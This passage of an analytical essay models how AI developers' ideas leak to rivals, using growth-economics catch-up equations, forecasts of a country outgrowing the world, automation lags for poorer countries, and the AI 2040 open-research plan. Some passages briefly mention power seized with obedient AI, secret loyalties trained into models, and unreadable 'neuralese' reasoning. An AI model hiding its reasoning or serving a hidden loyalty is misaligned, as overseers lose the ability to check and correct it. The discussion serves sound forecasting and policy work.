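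Some ideas also help developers more when they have less computing power. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering out low-quality data improves models trained with little computing power, but that not filtering works better with enough computing power.

Diminishing returns could make the leader's extra chips less valuable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even companies whose computing power grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expect small AI systems to dominate the market if useful data run out, or if new algorithms can't turn more data into much better performance.

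Whether the follower converges with the leader depends partly on how performance is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that if a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, the scores of cheap and expensive models eventually converge. If a measure has no limit, the gap usually persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with computing power. In their example, a software engineer who wants AI to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly eventually has little reason to pay for the most expensive model, while one who wants it to handle the longest possible tasks always has a reason to pay for it.

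Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. By that rule, a follower using the leader's methods with a fifth of its training compute would make only about 28 percent more errors. A customer with short tasks might not care. An AI doing research for weeks without help would have many more chances to make a serious mistake, so the same difference could matter much more during takeoff.

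A follower may also be able to buy access to the leader's models, which it could not afford to train itself. Developers with few chips can rent more for inference (running a finished model) or share the ones they have, as Chinese companies do in AI 2027. Five followers that each have a fifth of the leader's computing power could match it by working together.

This is harder during takeoff, when automated researchers need many chips to run and the leader may stop selling its best models. A follower with a copy of the leader's model and a fifth of its chips could run only about a fifth as many automated researchers.

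### What a forecast should model

If this view is right, a forecast should track each developer's computing power over time and how the developer divides it between training, experiments and running AI researchers. It should let the value of an idea vary with the size of the training run, and calculate the follower's lag from these inputs. It should also specify whether followers can rent chips or buy access to the leader's models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* names AI 2027 and GATE among forecasts that assume smooth gains in training efficiency at any level of computing power.

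A forecast still needs a leakage rate, because ideas may matter much more once AI speeds up research. The table below again uses the example of a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power. It assumes that methods work equally well at every scale, that the follower uses only leaked ideas, and that both developers' computing power still grows fivefold a year.

| Pace of algorithmic research | When ideas reach the follower | Capability gap | Time lag |
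|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Immediately | 5 times | 7 months |
| Ordinary | After 6 months | 8.7 times | 10 months |
| Ten times faster | Immediately | 5 times | 1.5 months |
| Ten times faster | After 6 months | 1,215 times | 7 months |

At the ordinary pace, the shortage of chips causes most of the lag, and keeping ideas secret for six months adds less than three months to it. When research is ten times faster, the same secrecy adds more than five months and raises the capability gap from a factor of 5 to more than 1,200. The larger gap again depends on a 243-fold gain from algorithms in six months, which may not be possible. If much of that gain required larger training runs, research would also speed up less than tenfold without more chips.

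## Catch-up equations from growth economics

A constant delay is the simplest way to model how ideas reach a follower. Nelson and Phelps (1966) tried this in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, found it unsatisfactory and proposed a gap-closing rule instead. Later economists built on that rule to explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't. Their equations could also describe AI developers, but small differences between the equations lead to very different predictions when a leader speeds up.

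### From a fixed lag to a gap-closing rule

Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why education is useful. Better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, presumably because they could judge from farm journals and official advice which methods were promising. Less educated farmers were wise to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded with a method.

Both models compare two levels of technology. T is the level producers would reach if they adopted every available technique immediately, and it grows at a constant rate g. A is the level they have actually reached.

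In the first model, practice follows the frontier after a lag of w years, which education shortens:

A(t) = T(t − w), so T/A = e^(gw)

This is the fixed lag that AI 2027 uses for DeepCent before the theft.

Nelson and Phelps called this model "not altogether satisfactory", because the lag doesn't depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. The same objection applies to AI. If six months of the leader's research starts to produce a 243-fold improvement instead of a 1.7-fold one, rivals have a much stronger reason to copy the leader, hire its staff or spy on it.

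In the second model, the follower's progress depends on the gap:

dA/dt = c × (T − A)

Here c is the catch-up speed, which rises with education. Dividing by A gives the follower's growth rate, c × (T/A − 1). A follower far behind grows faster than the frontier, which narrows the gap and slows the follower down. The gap is steady when both grow at rate g:

c × (T/A − 1) = g, so T/A = 1 + g/c

If software efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). With a c of 2.2, the leader is 1.5 times as efficient as the follower, which is a lag of 4.4 months. If the leader's progress then becomes ten times faster and c doesn't change, the leader ends up 6 times as efficient as the follower, but the lag falls to two months. If the lag had stayed at 4.4 months, the leader would have ended up 58 times as efficient.

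Raising the catch-up speed, c, also helps a follower more when the frontier moves faster. In this example, doubling c would raise the follower's level by 20 percent at the frontier's ordinary pace and by 71 percent at ten times that pace. If the frontier stops moving, any follower with a c above zero eventually closes the gap.

### Three catch-up curves

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the second model to countries, using the leading country's productivity as T and letting followers do some research of their own. The version published in 2005 compares the same two forms of catch-up, exponential and logistic. The 2002 draft also has a more general equation that includes a third, logarithmic form as a special case.

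In all three, the follower's growth rate is n plus a catch-up term, where n is the growth rate it would achieve through its own research. The leader grows at a faster rate, g. The gap is steady when the catch-up term equals g − n. Solving for T/A gives the steady gaps below. The last column assumes that the follower does no research of its own and that c stays constant.

| Form | Catch-up term | Steady gap, T/A | Time lag when the leader speeds up |
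|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | c × (T/A − 1) | 1 + (g − n)/c | Shrinks |
| Logarithmic | c × ln(T/A) | e^((g − n)/c) | Stays at 1/c |
| Logistic | c × (1 − A/T) | 1 / (1 − (g − n)/c), if g − n is less than c | Grows, and has no limit once g reaches c |

In the exponential and logarithmic forms, the catch-up term can grow without limit, so a follower that falls far enough behind always ends up growing as fast as the leader. In the logistic form, the term cannot exceed c, so if the shortfall is c or more, the follower falls further behind forever.

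If c is 1.1 in the logistic form, copying alone could at most triple the follower's efficiency each year, even if the leader were a million times ahead. If the leader's efficiency grew at ten times the ordinary rate, the follower's own research would have to raise its efficiency at more than 90 percent of the leader's rate to keep the gap from widening forever.

Benhabib and Spiegel combine the three forms in one catch-up term, (c/s) × (1 − (A/T)^s), where s sets the shape of the curve. Setting s to 1 gives the logistic form, setting it to −1 gives the exponential form, and the term approaches the logarithmic form as s approaches zero.

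The three forms are hard to tell apart in a close race. If the shortfall is a tenth of c, they all predict that the leader is 10 or 11 percent ahead. Their predictions differ widely only when the gap is large, so a forecast of a decisive lead depends on which form it uses.

### What each form assumes about leaks

The logarithmic form can describe algorithmic insights leaking from the leader to the follower. Suppose every insight multiplies efficiency by the same factor, the follower finds none itself, and each of the leader's private insights has the same chance of leaking every month. The number that leak each month is then, on average, proportional to the number still private, which is proportional to the logarithm of the capability gap.

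If an insight takes six months to leak on average, the leak rate c is 2 a year. The steady gap is then a factor of 1.7 at the ordinary pace and a factor of 243 at ten times that pace, the same as with a fixed six-month lag. Assuming a fixed lag therefore gives much the same long-run prediction as assuming a constant leak rate and a follower that does no research.

The two predictions differ while the gap is still opening. Six months after the leader speeds up, the gap has reached its full 243-fold size under a fixed lag, but only about 39-fold under random leaks, because some of the new insights arrive early. A takeoff that lasts a few months could end long before the gap reaches its steady value.

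The exponential form would fit better if having more uncopied ideas made copying much more productive, for instance because the follower could take the most valuable ones first. The logistic form would fit Bostrom's distant follower, which is too far behind to understand what leaks. Such difficulty seems plausible for insights that build on earlier private ones, but less plausible for a self-contained trick.

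### What the evidence from countries supports

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the forms on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured each country's total factor productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital). They used years of schooling to represent a country's ability to innovate and to copy. Their main estimate of s was 2.3, which favours the logistic form.

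Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult to grow faster than the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years. They call the prediction reassuring, though not a formal test of their model.

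The evidence for the logistic form is fairly weak. The main estimate rules out an s of zero or less only at the 10 percent significance level. An estimate that uses average schooling over the whole period, instead of schooling at the start, doesn't rule out zero, which corresponds to the logarithmic form. A few years of data on a handful of AI developers won't distinguish the curves, since 35 years of data on 84 countries barely can.

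### What copying costs

In all these equations, followers get ideas at no cost. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) instead derives catch-up from the cost of copying. Followers converge towards leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, and their growth slows as copying gets more expensive.

Benhabib and Spiegel give a simplified version in which T and A are the numbers of products the leader and the follower can make. Copying one more product costs η × (A/T)^σ. The symbol η (eta) is what copying would cost a follower that had drawn level, and σ (sigma) is how steeply the cost rises as the follower gets closer. If the follower has an amount P to spend on copying for each product it already makes, the steady gap is:

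T/A = (η × g / P)^(1/σ)

If the leader becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the gap becomes ten times wider when σ is 1, but only 3.2 times wider when σ is 2. The follower could keep the gap from widening by spending ten times as much on copying. For an AI developer, P would include the researchers and chips it uses to reproduce rivals' work. Better security at the leader would raise η.

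Leaks may also slow the leader. Barro and Sala-i-Martin point out that when property rights over inventions are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy. An AI company whose methods always reach its rivals within weeks might invest less in research. Apart from GATE's optional R&D wedge, the takeoff models discussed earlier leave this effect out. The equations in this section also omit it, since they treat g as independent of c.

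### Absorptive capacity and unsuitable technology

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, let firms behind the frontier choose how much effort to put into adopting its technology. Each unit of effort brings in new technology at a rate of a × (T/A)^ε, where a is absorptive capacity and ε (epsilon) is how strongly being behind helps. In the long run, the follower's level relative to the frontier is:

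A/T = (a × π / (k × (ρ + g)))^(1/ε)

- **π** (pi) is the profit a firm expects from each new technology, after possible losses to corruption or expropriation.
- **k** is the cost of a unit of adoption effort.
- **ρ** (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future.
- **g** is the growth rate of the frontier.

With the illustrative values that Acemoglu and colleagues use for one of their diagrams, the frontier grows by 1.5 percent a year and the follower settles at 55 percent of the frontier's level. If the frontier grew ten times as fast, the same follower would settle at 10 percent.

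Greater absorptive capacity raises the follower's level relative to the frontier but not its long-run growth rate. A follower with less of it falls further behind until copying becomes easy enough for it to grow as fast as the frontier. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this may not happen for countries that are behind by more than some threshold. Such countries could become much worse at absorbing frontier technology and might keep falling behind indefinitely, as in the logistic form.

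Absorptive capacity in this model depends on things like education and management. Frontier technology can also be unsuitable for a capable follower. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on crop seeds, which are much less likely to spread to countries whose crops face different pests. Similarly, AI training methods that work best at large scale are less useful to developers with little compute.

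Computing power might also create a threshold. *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) models countries that absorb the leader's knowledge by investing in machinery and other capital. Firms in a follower country pay to adopt frontier technology only if the capital gap lies between two limits. If the gap is too wide, adoption costs more than it brings in, and if the gap is too narrow, the extra profit doesn't cover the fixed cost.

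Using data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, Parello and Venturini put the lower threshold at roughly a quarter of American capital per worker. Chips may play a similar role to capital for AI developers, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold. If it did apply, the follower in the earlier examples, which has a fifth of the leader's chips, would be just below it.

### Arrival, use and research

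A single technology gap can hide the difference between when a technology arrives and how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2014) define diffusion as the accumulation of technology "across adopters and over time" that results from individual decisions to adopt it. By that definition, diffusion begins with a country's first telephone and continues as more people adopt it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in 1950, more than 70 years after the telephone was invented, richer countries still had more lines per person.

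For an AI developer, the arrival lag is the time until its researchers learn a method, and the intensity of use is how widely the company applies it. If a follower knows all the leader's methods but has a fifth of its chips, its arrival lag is zero and its intensity of use is lower than the leader's.

*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of delay. Barriers to adoption keep producers from using foreign ideas, while barriers to research spillovers keep researchers from building on them. The paper fits a model with both barriers to data on innovation, output and population in 63 countries between 1500 and 1999.

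Barriers to research tended to be stronger than barriers to adoption, but adoption barriers explained nearly nine-tenths of the differences in output per person by 1900. Removing the research barriers would have raised world output without changing its distribution much.

In AI, a company that rents a rival's model has adopted the technology without learning how to build it. The distinction between adopting and learning becomes less clear once the model can do research, because a follower that rents it also speeds up its own discoveries.

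Buera and colleagues also find that if barriers stay the same, faster innovation widens the differences in output between countries, which fits the great divergence in incomes after the Industrial Revolution. This is some of the best historical support for expecting gaps between AI developers to widen if leaks don't speed up, though it comes from a fitted model and from changes that took generations.

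### How far the equations apply to AI developers

In Nelson and Phelps's paper, T is knowledge that anyone could use, such as the methods in farm journals. An AI leader keeps part of its knowledge secret. A forecaster could allow for this by assuming that each idea stays secret for a fixed time d, after which followers adopt it at the usual speed. In the exponential form, the steady gap for a follower with no research of its own would be:

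T/A = e^(gd) × (1 + g/c)

With three months of secrecy and a c of 2.2, the gap is about 2 times at the ordinary pace. When the leader is ten times faster, the gap is 94 times, compared with 6 times without secrecy. Even a short delay can outweigh the effect of the gap-closing rule if it doesn't shrink as research accelerates.

AI developers might also all accelerate at once. In the three catch-up curves, the steady gap depends only on (g − n)/c. If the leader's research, the follower's research and copying all become ten times faster, the gap stays the same and the time lag falls to a tenth of its previous length. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying would speed up as much as invention, which in these equations means whether c would rise in proportion to g.

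Economists can often treat c as constant because a population's education changes slowly. An AI developer's ability to copy may depend on the quality of its own AI, which could improve within weeks. A follower with worse AI would then be worse at copying, and could fall behind permanently even if the equation had no ceiling. If it bought or stole better AI, its c could rise sharply almost overnight, which has no close parallel among countries.

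If algorithmic progress levelled off, the leader's advantage in algorithms would shrink gradually. In the logarithmic form with c = 2, a 243-fold gap would fall to 16-fold after about four months and 4-fold after about eight.

These equations also assume that there is one permanent leader and that ideas flow in one direction. In *Innovation and Inequality in a Small World* (Lindner and Strulik, 2017), each country learns only from the countries it is linked to, mainly through personal contact. Countries can then overtake one another, and the leader can lose its place. This seems closer to the AI industry, where OpenAI has already lost a clear lead. But a forecaster would have to guess which companies are linked and how much they learn from each other.

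Most of the quantities in the equations have a counterpart in AI, but few have usable data:

| Quantity | Counterpart for AI developers | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's growth, g | Growth in the leader's software efficiency | Roughly a tripling each year for the field, with little on any one company's private methods |
| Follower's own growth, n | Progress from ideas the follower finds itself | No estimate that separates these from copied ideas |
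| Catch-up speed, c | How fast the follower learns and applies the leader's ideas | Guesses |
| Absorptive capacity, a | Research staff, computing power and experience | Rough counts of staff and chips, but not how much they speed up copying |
| Secrecy, d | How long an insight stays exclusive | Expert judgements that range from weeks to perhaps years |
| Shape of the curve, s | Whether a distant follower copies more easily or less easily | Nothing direct |

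The lack of separate data on n and c matters most when a leader tries to stop leaks. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples every year and a follower stays six months behind. In the logarithmic form, this fits a follower that does no research and learns each idea after six months on average. It fits equally well if the follower's own research raises its efficiency at 90 percent of the leader's growth rate and ideas take five years to leak on average.

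If the leader then stopped every leak, the gap after a year would be 5.2 times in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. Someone who knows only that the follower is six months behind can't tell which to expect.

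## Forecasts of whole economies: outgrowing the world or catching up later

Countries copy one another's machines and management methods as well as their research ideas. Two recent forecasts consider how this copying might work once AI and robots can do most jobs. In a 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others combined. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, estimates how much income poorer countries would lose by adopting the new machines late. Both assume that AI greatly speeds up economic growth, which Davidson acknowledges most economists don't expect.

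### Why a larger economy pulls away

Davidson starts with countries that neither trade nor copy one another. Each country's output follows the same hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate on this curve is k × Y, so it doubles each time the country's output doubles. Davidson expects something like this because AI would let a country invest its output in creating more labour, which would produce more output.

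In his example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one. If American output starts out growing by 3 percent a year, British output on this curve grows by less than 0.4 percent. After 30 years, American output is ten times its starting level, British output has risen by 13 percent, and the American economy is 71 times the size of the British one. American output becomes infinite just over three years later, so the curve can describe only part of any real path.

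A footnote in the essay shows how fast growth has to become. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries speed up until output doubles every two years, a leader still 14 years ahead is ahead by seven doublings. Its economy is then 128 times as large as the other's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

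### Trade and the need for more than half of world output

Countries that trade heavily grow more like a single economy, so Davidson applies the equation to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc, it would start out growing three times as fast as the United States. By the time the bloc's output became infinite in the equation, American output would have risen by only 50%. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

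Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. He compares this to Britain, whose share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If AI similarly multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, the American share would rise to about 72 percent. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half.

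Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, though the shares he lists add up to only 50.5 percent. By the method in his footnote, a bloc of that size would be only eight months ahead of everyone else, so output would have to double every five weeks to create the same 128-fold gap. He finds doubling times of a few weeks plausible at the limits of technology.

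A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, for example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-production machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, leaving the leader's share unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept a brief loss if its economy would soon double every year or even every week. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

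But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost half, both sides would produce the same amount.

### Why diffusion is the hardest objection

A large enough leader could cope with both problems by accepting slower growth for a while. Copying is harder to deal with. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies.

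Davidson doubts that a leader could easily keep its technology to itself. Foreign customers can take apart a chip or a robot, or distill a model they rent. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Each sale benefits the buyer and the seller, but it also helps the buyer's country learn to make the product, which reduces the leading country's share of future output. The seller has no reason to consider that loss, so to prevent it the government would have to ban many sales that make the country richer.

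Davidson also expects foreign factories to make much of the new technology. AI provides mental work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. He leaves open whether American companies could keep most of the profits or instruct their AI not to help foreign companies copy the technology.

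Davidson's final objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He finds this objection less serious, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

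Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also attempt it. He is more uncertain about diffusion than about anything else in the essay.

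### What a diffusion term would change

The essay's equation has no term for diffusion, so readers can't test how the speed of copying affects the results. Some other models include one. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country that imports AI approaches the global frontier at an adjustable speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader.

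Even copying with a fixed lag would greatly reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose output doubles every two years, and a follower makes no discoveries of its own but copies each of the leader's technologies after five years. If the two economies are otherwise alike, the leader's is 5.7 times as large as the follower's, compared with 128 times in Davidson's example without copying. For the leader to produce 99 percent of their combined output, the lag must be at least 6.6 doubling times. That is 13 years if output doubles every two years, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

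Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on whether copying speeds up along with growth, which Kokotajlo disputes because he expects leaks to run at human pace.

### From economic size to domination

A country could outgrow the world and still not dominate it for long. Davidson notes that growth would stop once the leader reached the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. The leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth.

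Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that the essay overlooked nuclear weapons. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dominate Russia because Russia could retaliate. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably let the leader eventually disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

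Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up would have to double its capital every month. Davidson thought this too fast for the period just after AI could do all human work, when he expected doublings to take about a year. He later called it more plausible because the company's AI would have improved further by then. A company could also control diffusion more easily than a country could, since it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals.

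### Why machines reach poorer countries later

Latham-Proença wrote his note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, to explain an online calculator. He treats an economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. A business gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. The machine's cost is:

machine cost = ω × κ × e^(−λt)

- **κ** (kappa) is how hard the task is to automate.
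- **ω** (omega) covers whatever makes machines expensive or ineffective in a particular country, such as high interest rates, tariffs or unreliable electricity.
- **λ** (lambda) is the rate at which machine costs fall each year.
- **t** is the number of years since the wave of automation began in the leading economies.

If c is the cost of having a person do the task, automation starts to pay when t = ln(ωκ/c) / λ. Subtracting the leading economy's date from the poorer economy's date gives the adoption lag:

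D = (1/λ) × ln[(ω_poor / c_poor) / (ω_lead / c_lead)]

Task difficulty, κ, cancels out, so the poorer country automates every task D years later. If machines are ten times less competitive with human labour in the poorer country, machine costs have to halve about 3.3 more times before automation pays there. If they halve every three years, the lag is ten years.

The companion post, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. The robot saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. By the formula, this difference in wages alone would cause a 15-year lag. But a worker in a poorer country may get less done in a year, which would make the difference in labour cost per task smaller than the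 difference in wages.

Latham-Proença can't measure the tenfold disadvantage directly, so he infers it from the ten-year lag, which he bases on Comin and Mestieri's estimates for earlier technologies. He also lists the formula as a cross-check on the lag, but it provides little independent support unless someone measures the disadvantage separately.

### How a ten-year lag becomes a fivefold gap

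In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. Poorer countries get the same 16-point boost ten years later. Latham-Proença compares their income with what they would have earned if the boost had reached them immediately. By year 25, the immediate adopters have had the equivalent of ten more years of the full boost:

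income gap = e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

This gap is between two possible futures for the same countries, so it doesn't include how far they already lag behind rich ones. It widens for 25 years and then stays constant, because nothing in the model closes it.

The inputs are uncertain. The 18 percent comes from a theoretical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Latham-Proença says it isn't an empirical estimate. The 15-year takeoff is a compromise between rapid progress in software and the slow spread of earlier technologies. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* mentions in its footnotes that electric motors took 40 years to take over American factories.

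Users of the calculator can change these values. The table below applies the formula for the final gap to some of the alternatives Latham-Proença considers.

| Change to the central scenario | Final income gap |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 times |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 times |
| Lag of 20 years | 24.5 times |
| Machines take over only three-quarters of the tasks people do now | 2.7 times |
| Machines take over only half of those tasks | 1.8 times |
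| Full automation brings growth of 10 percent a year | 2.2 times |
| Full automation brings growth of 30 percent a year | 16 times |

### Testing the fixed lag

The lag stays at ten years only if machine costs keep falling at the same rate. If AI made costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the formula would give a lag of five years. With the same growth boost, the final gap would fall from 4.95 times to about 2.2 times. Faster technical progress would reduce the gap even if the leading economies did nothing to help.

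The takeoff would also be shorter. In an appendix, Latham-Proença shows that the ratio of the lag to the length of the takeoff doesn't depend on how fast machine costs fall. With his central values, the lag is always two-thirds as long as the takeoff.

The calculator, however, lets users change the length of the takeoff and the lag separately. If they shorten the takeoff from 15 years to 5 but leave the lag at 10, the estimated welfare loss over 25 years rises by almost half. If the lag also fell by two-thirds, the loss would be only a little over half the central estimate, by a rough calculation. A faster takeoff can therefore look worse or better for poorer countries, depending on whether the user also shortens the lag. Latham-Proença acknowledges that a fast takeoff and a long lag don't fit together well.

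They could occur together if most tasks were about equally hard to automate. Within each country, machines would then take over most tasks at nearly the same time, but this would still happen ten years later in poorer countries.

Cheaper machines might also make the leading economies grow faster. If the growth boost doubled to 32 percentage points while the lag halved, the gap would still be 4.95 times. Latham-Proença sets the boost separately from the rate at which machine costs fall, so the model can't show whether cheaper machines would increase the boost.

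The lag could also get longer. If costs halve every three years, each doubling of a country's disadvantage adds three years to the lag. Coefficient Giving expects investment to flow from poor countries to rich ones during takeoff, which would raise interest rates in poor countries and make machines harder to afford. Higher returns could encourage earlier adoption, but Latham-Proença notes that this may not help countries that lack electricity or skilled staff, or that can't outbid high-wage countries for a limited supply of machines.

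Some countries might never reach the same level of automation. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, pointed out that many follower countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Andersen also worried that AI would automate the low-wage work that helped other countries catch up. The post concedes that assuming every country eventually gets the same boost is probably too optimistic.

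### Withheld technology and unaffordable machines

In Davidson's essay, a leader can hold followers back by keeping technology from them. Latham-Proença's model involves no secrecy, and if the leading economies published every design, businesses elsewhere would still wait to automate until machines became cheaper than people. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which advanced countries benefit more from better robots because their economies are already more productive.

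The two forecasts also consider different follower countries. Davidson uses Germany as his example, which already has factories and skilled workers that could use the technology it copies. Latham-Proença considers low- and middle-income countries other than China, which he counts among the leading economies. His model treats the leading economies as a single frontier, so it can't show whether the United States would outgrow China.

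Export controls could still be included in his formula as part of ω. If they made machines eight times as expensive for a follower, they would add nine years to the lag and raise the final gap from 4.95-fold to 21-fold. A 99-fold gap would need a lag of 29 years, which implies a cost disadvantage of about 760 times. At 18 percent growth, a bloc would therefore have to cut its rivals off almost completely to outgrow the world. Weaker controls could be enough if its economy grew much faster, as Davidson thinks possible.

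Latham-Proença describes four ways the gap could develop after year 25. It stays at about five times if growth remains high everywhere, and keeps widening if the boost never stops increasing. It closes if the boost fades, because poorer countries still benefit for a while after the leading economies slow down. It also closes if poorer countries start to grow faster than the leaders. He thinks that would require growth to come mainly from ideas anyone can copy for free, rather than from machines that countries have to buy.

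## AI 2040: what happens if all frontier research is published

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, anyone can copy most of the leading developers' ideas for free, but governments control the machines. Three of its six authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean, also worked on AI 2027. The AI Futures Project recommends the scenario as "the least bad plan we currently know of" but doesn't predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

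In the story, the United States and China halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. They then let it resume under joint monitoring, with nearly all of it open to the public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Lawfare, the group calls this way of testing a policy "scenario scrutiny," which means writing out in detail how the policy might work in practice. Doing so can expose gaps in a plan, but a good ending in the story is not evidence that the plan would work.

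### How publication removes the reward for secrecy

Under the plan, developers can train models and run experiments only in research datacentres. These datacentres store model weights, some datasets and some training settings in a database that no person can read. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning go into a second database. Anyone may request material from the second database, and whatever leaves the datacentre becomes public.

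Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second protects the weights. At that speed, a 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3 in AI 2027, would take almost four months to copy, even if the thief used the whole connection. The kilobyte of important secrets that Dean imagined leaking each month would take about a thousandth of a second.

The public can also buy computing power inside these datacentres and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

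At present, a developer that finds a better training method can use it for weeks or months before its rivals do. Under the plan, rivals can see the method almost immediately, so the developer pays for the research but gets hardly any lead. AI 2040 gives the example of "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think readable reasoning makes AI safer, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. No company would need to work on it if they could all see that no one else was seriously attempting it.

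One commenter objected that this neglects the advantage of moving first. A developer that starts a training run with a new method a month before anyone else may still have the better model for a month. Some reward would remain, though much less than there is now.

Another commenter pointed out that companies tend to underinvest in anything they have to give away. A co-author replied that this was "a feature, not a bug", because the group wants algorithms to improve slowly. Barro and Sala-i-Martin treated a weak incentive to invent as a harm caused by poorly defined property rights, whereas Plan A relies on it to slow algorithmic progress. This also bears on Bostrom's worry that openness would tighten a race, since the plan combines openness with an agreement on how fast anyone may advance.

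AI 2040 supports publication mainly so that outside experts can check developers' safety claims and governments don't have to rely on the companies they regulate. Publication is also meant to make it harder for a company or government to train secret loyalties into an AI. Slowing the race is a less important reason.

### Why the plan depends on controlling chips

If everyone can read how to build the most advanced AI, controlling the chips is the remaining way to stop someone from building it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would trace chips using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move these to licensed datacentres, where each side's auditors could check the monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten expects this equipment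 to take a year or two to develop.

As a further guarantee, American computing power would move to places such as Mongolia, where China could bomb it if the United States broke the agreement. AI 2040 calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

The countries in the agreement also try to get most of their progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because any covert project can use a published algorithm but not the chips in a monitored datacentre.

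AI 2040 lists new architectures and better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training) among the algorithmic advances that are easy to communicate. It predicts that three other kinds would spread poorly: huge libraries of practice environments for reinforcement learning, software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale. Regulators would steer companies towards these three kinds where possible.

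A library of environments is too large to memorise, and hardware-specific software helps little if someone has different chips. Methods that need scale may matter most, since much past progress seems to have depended on them.

### A covert project that can read everything

AI 2040 combines a model of AI progress with a model of covert projects. It estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in Nvidia H100 chips), before any allowance for later detection.

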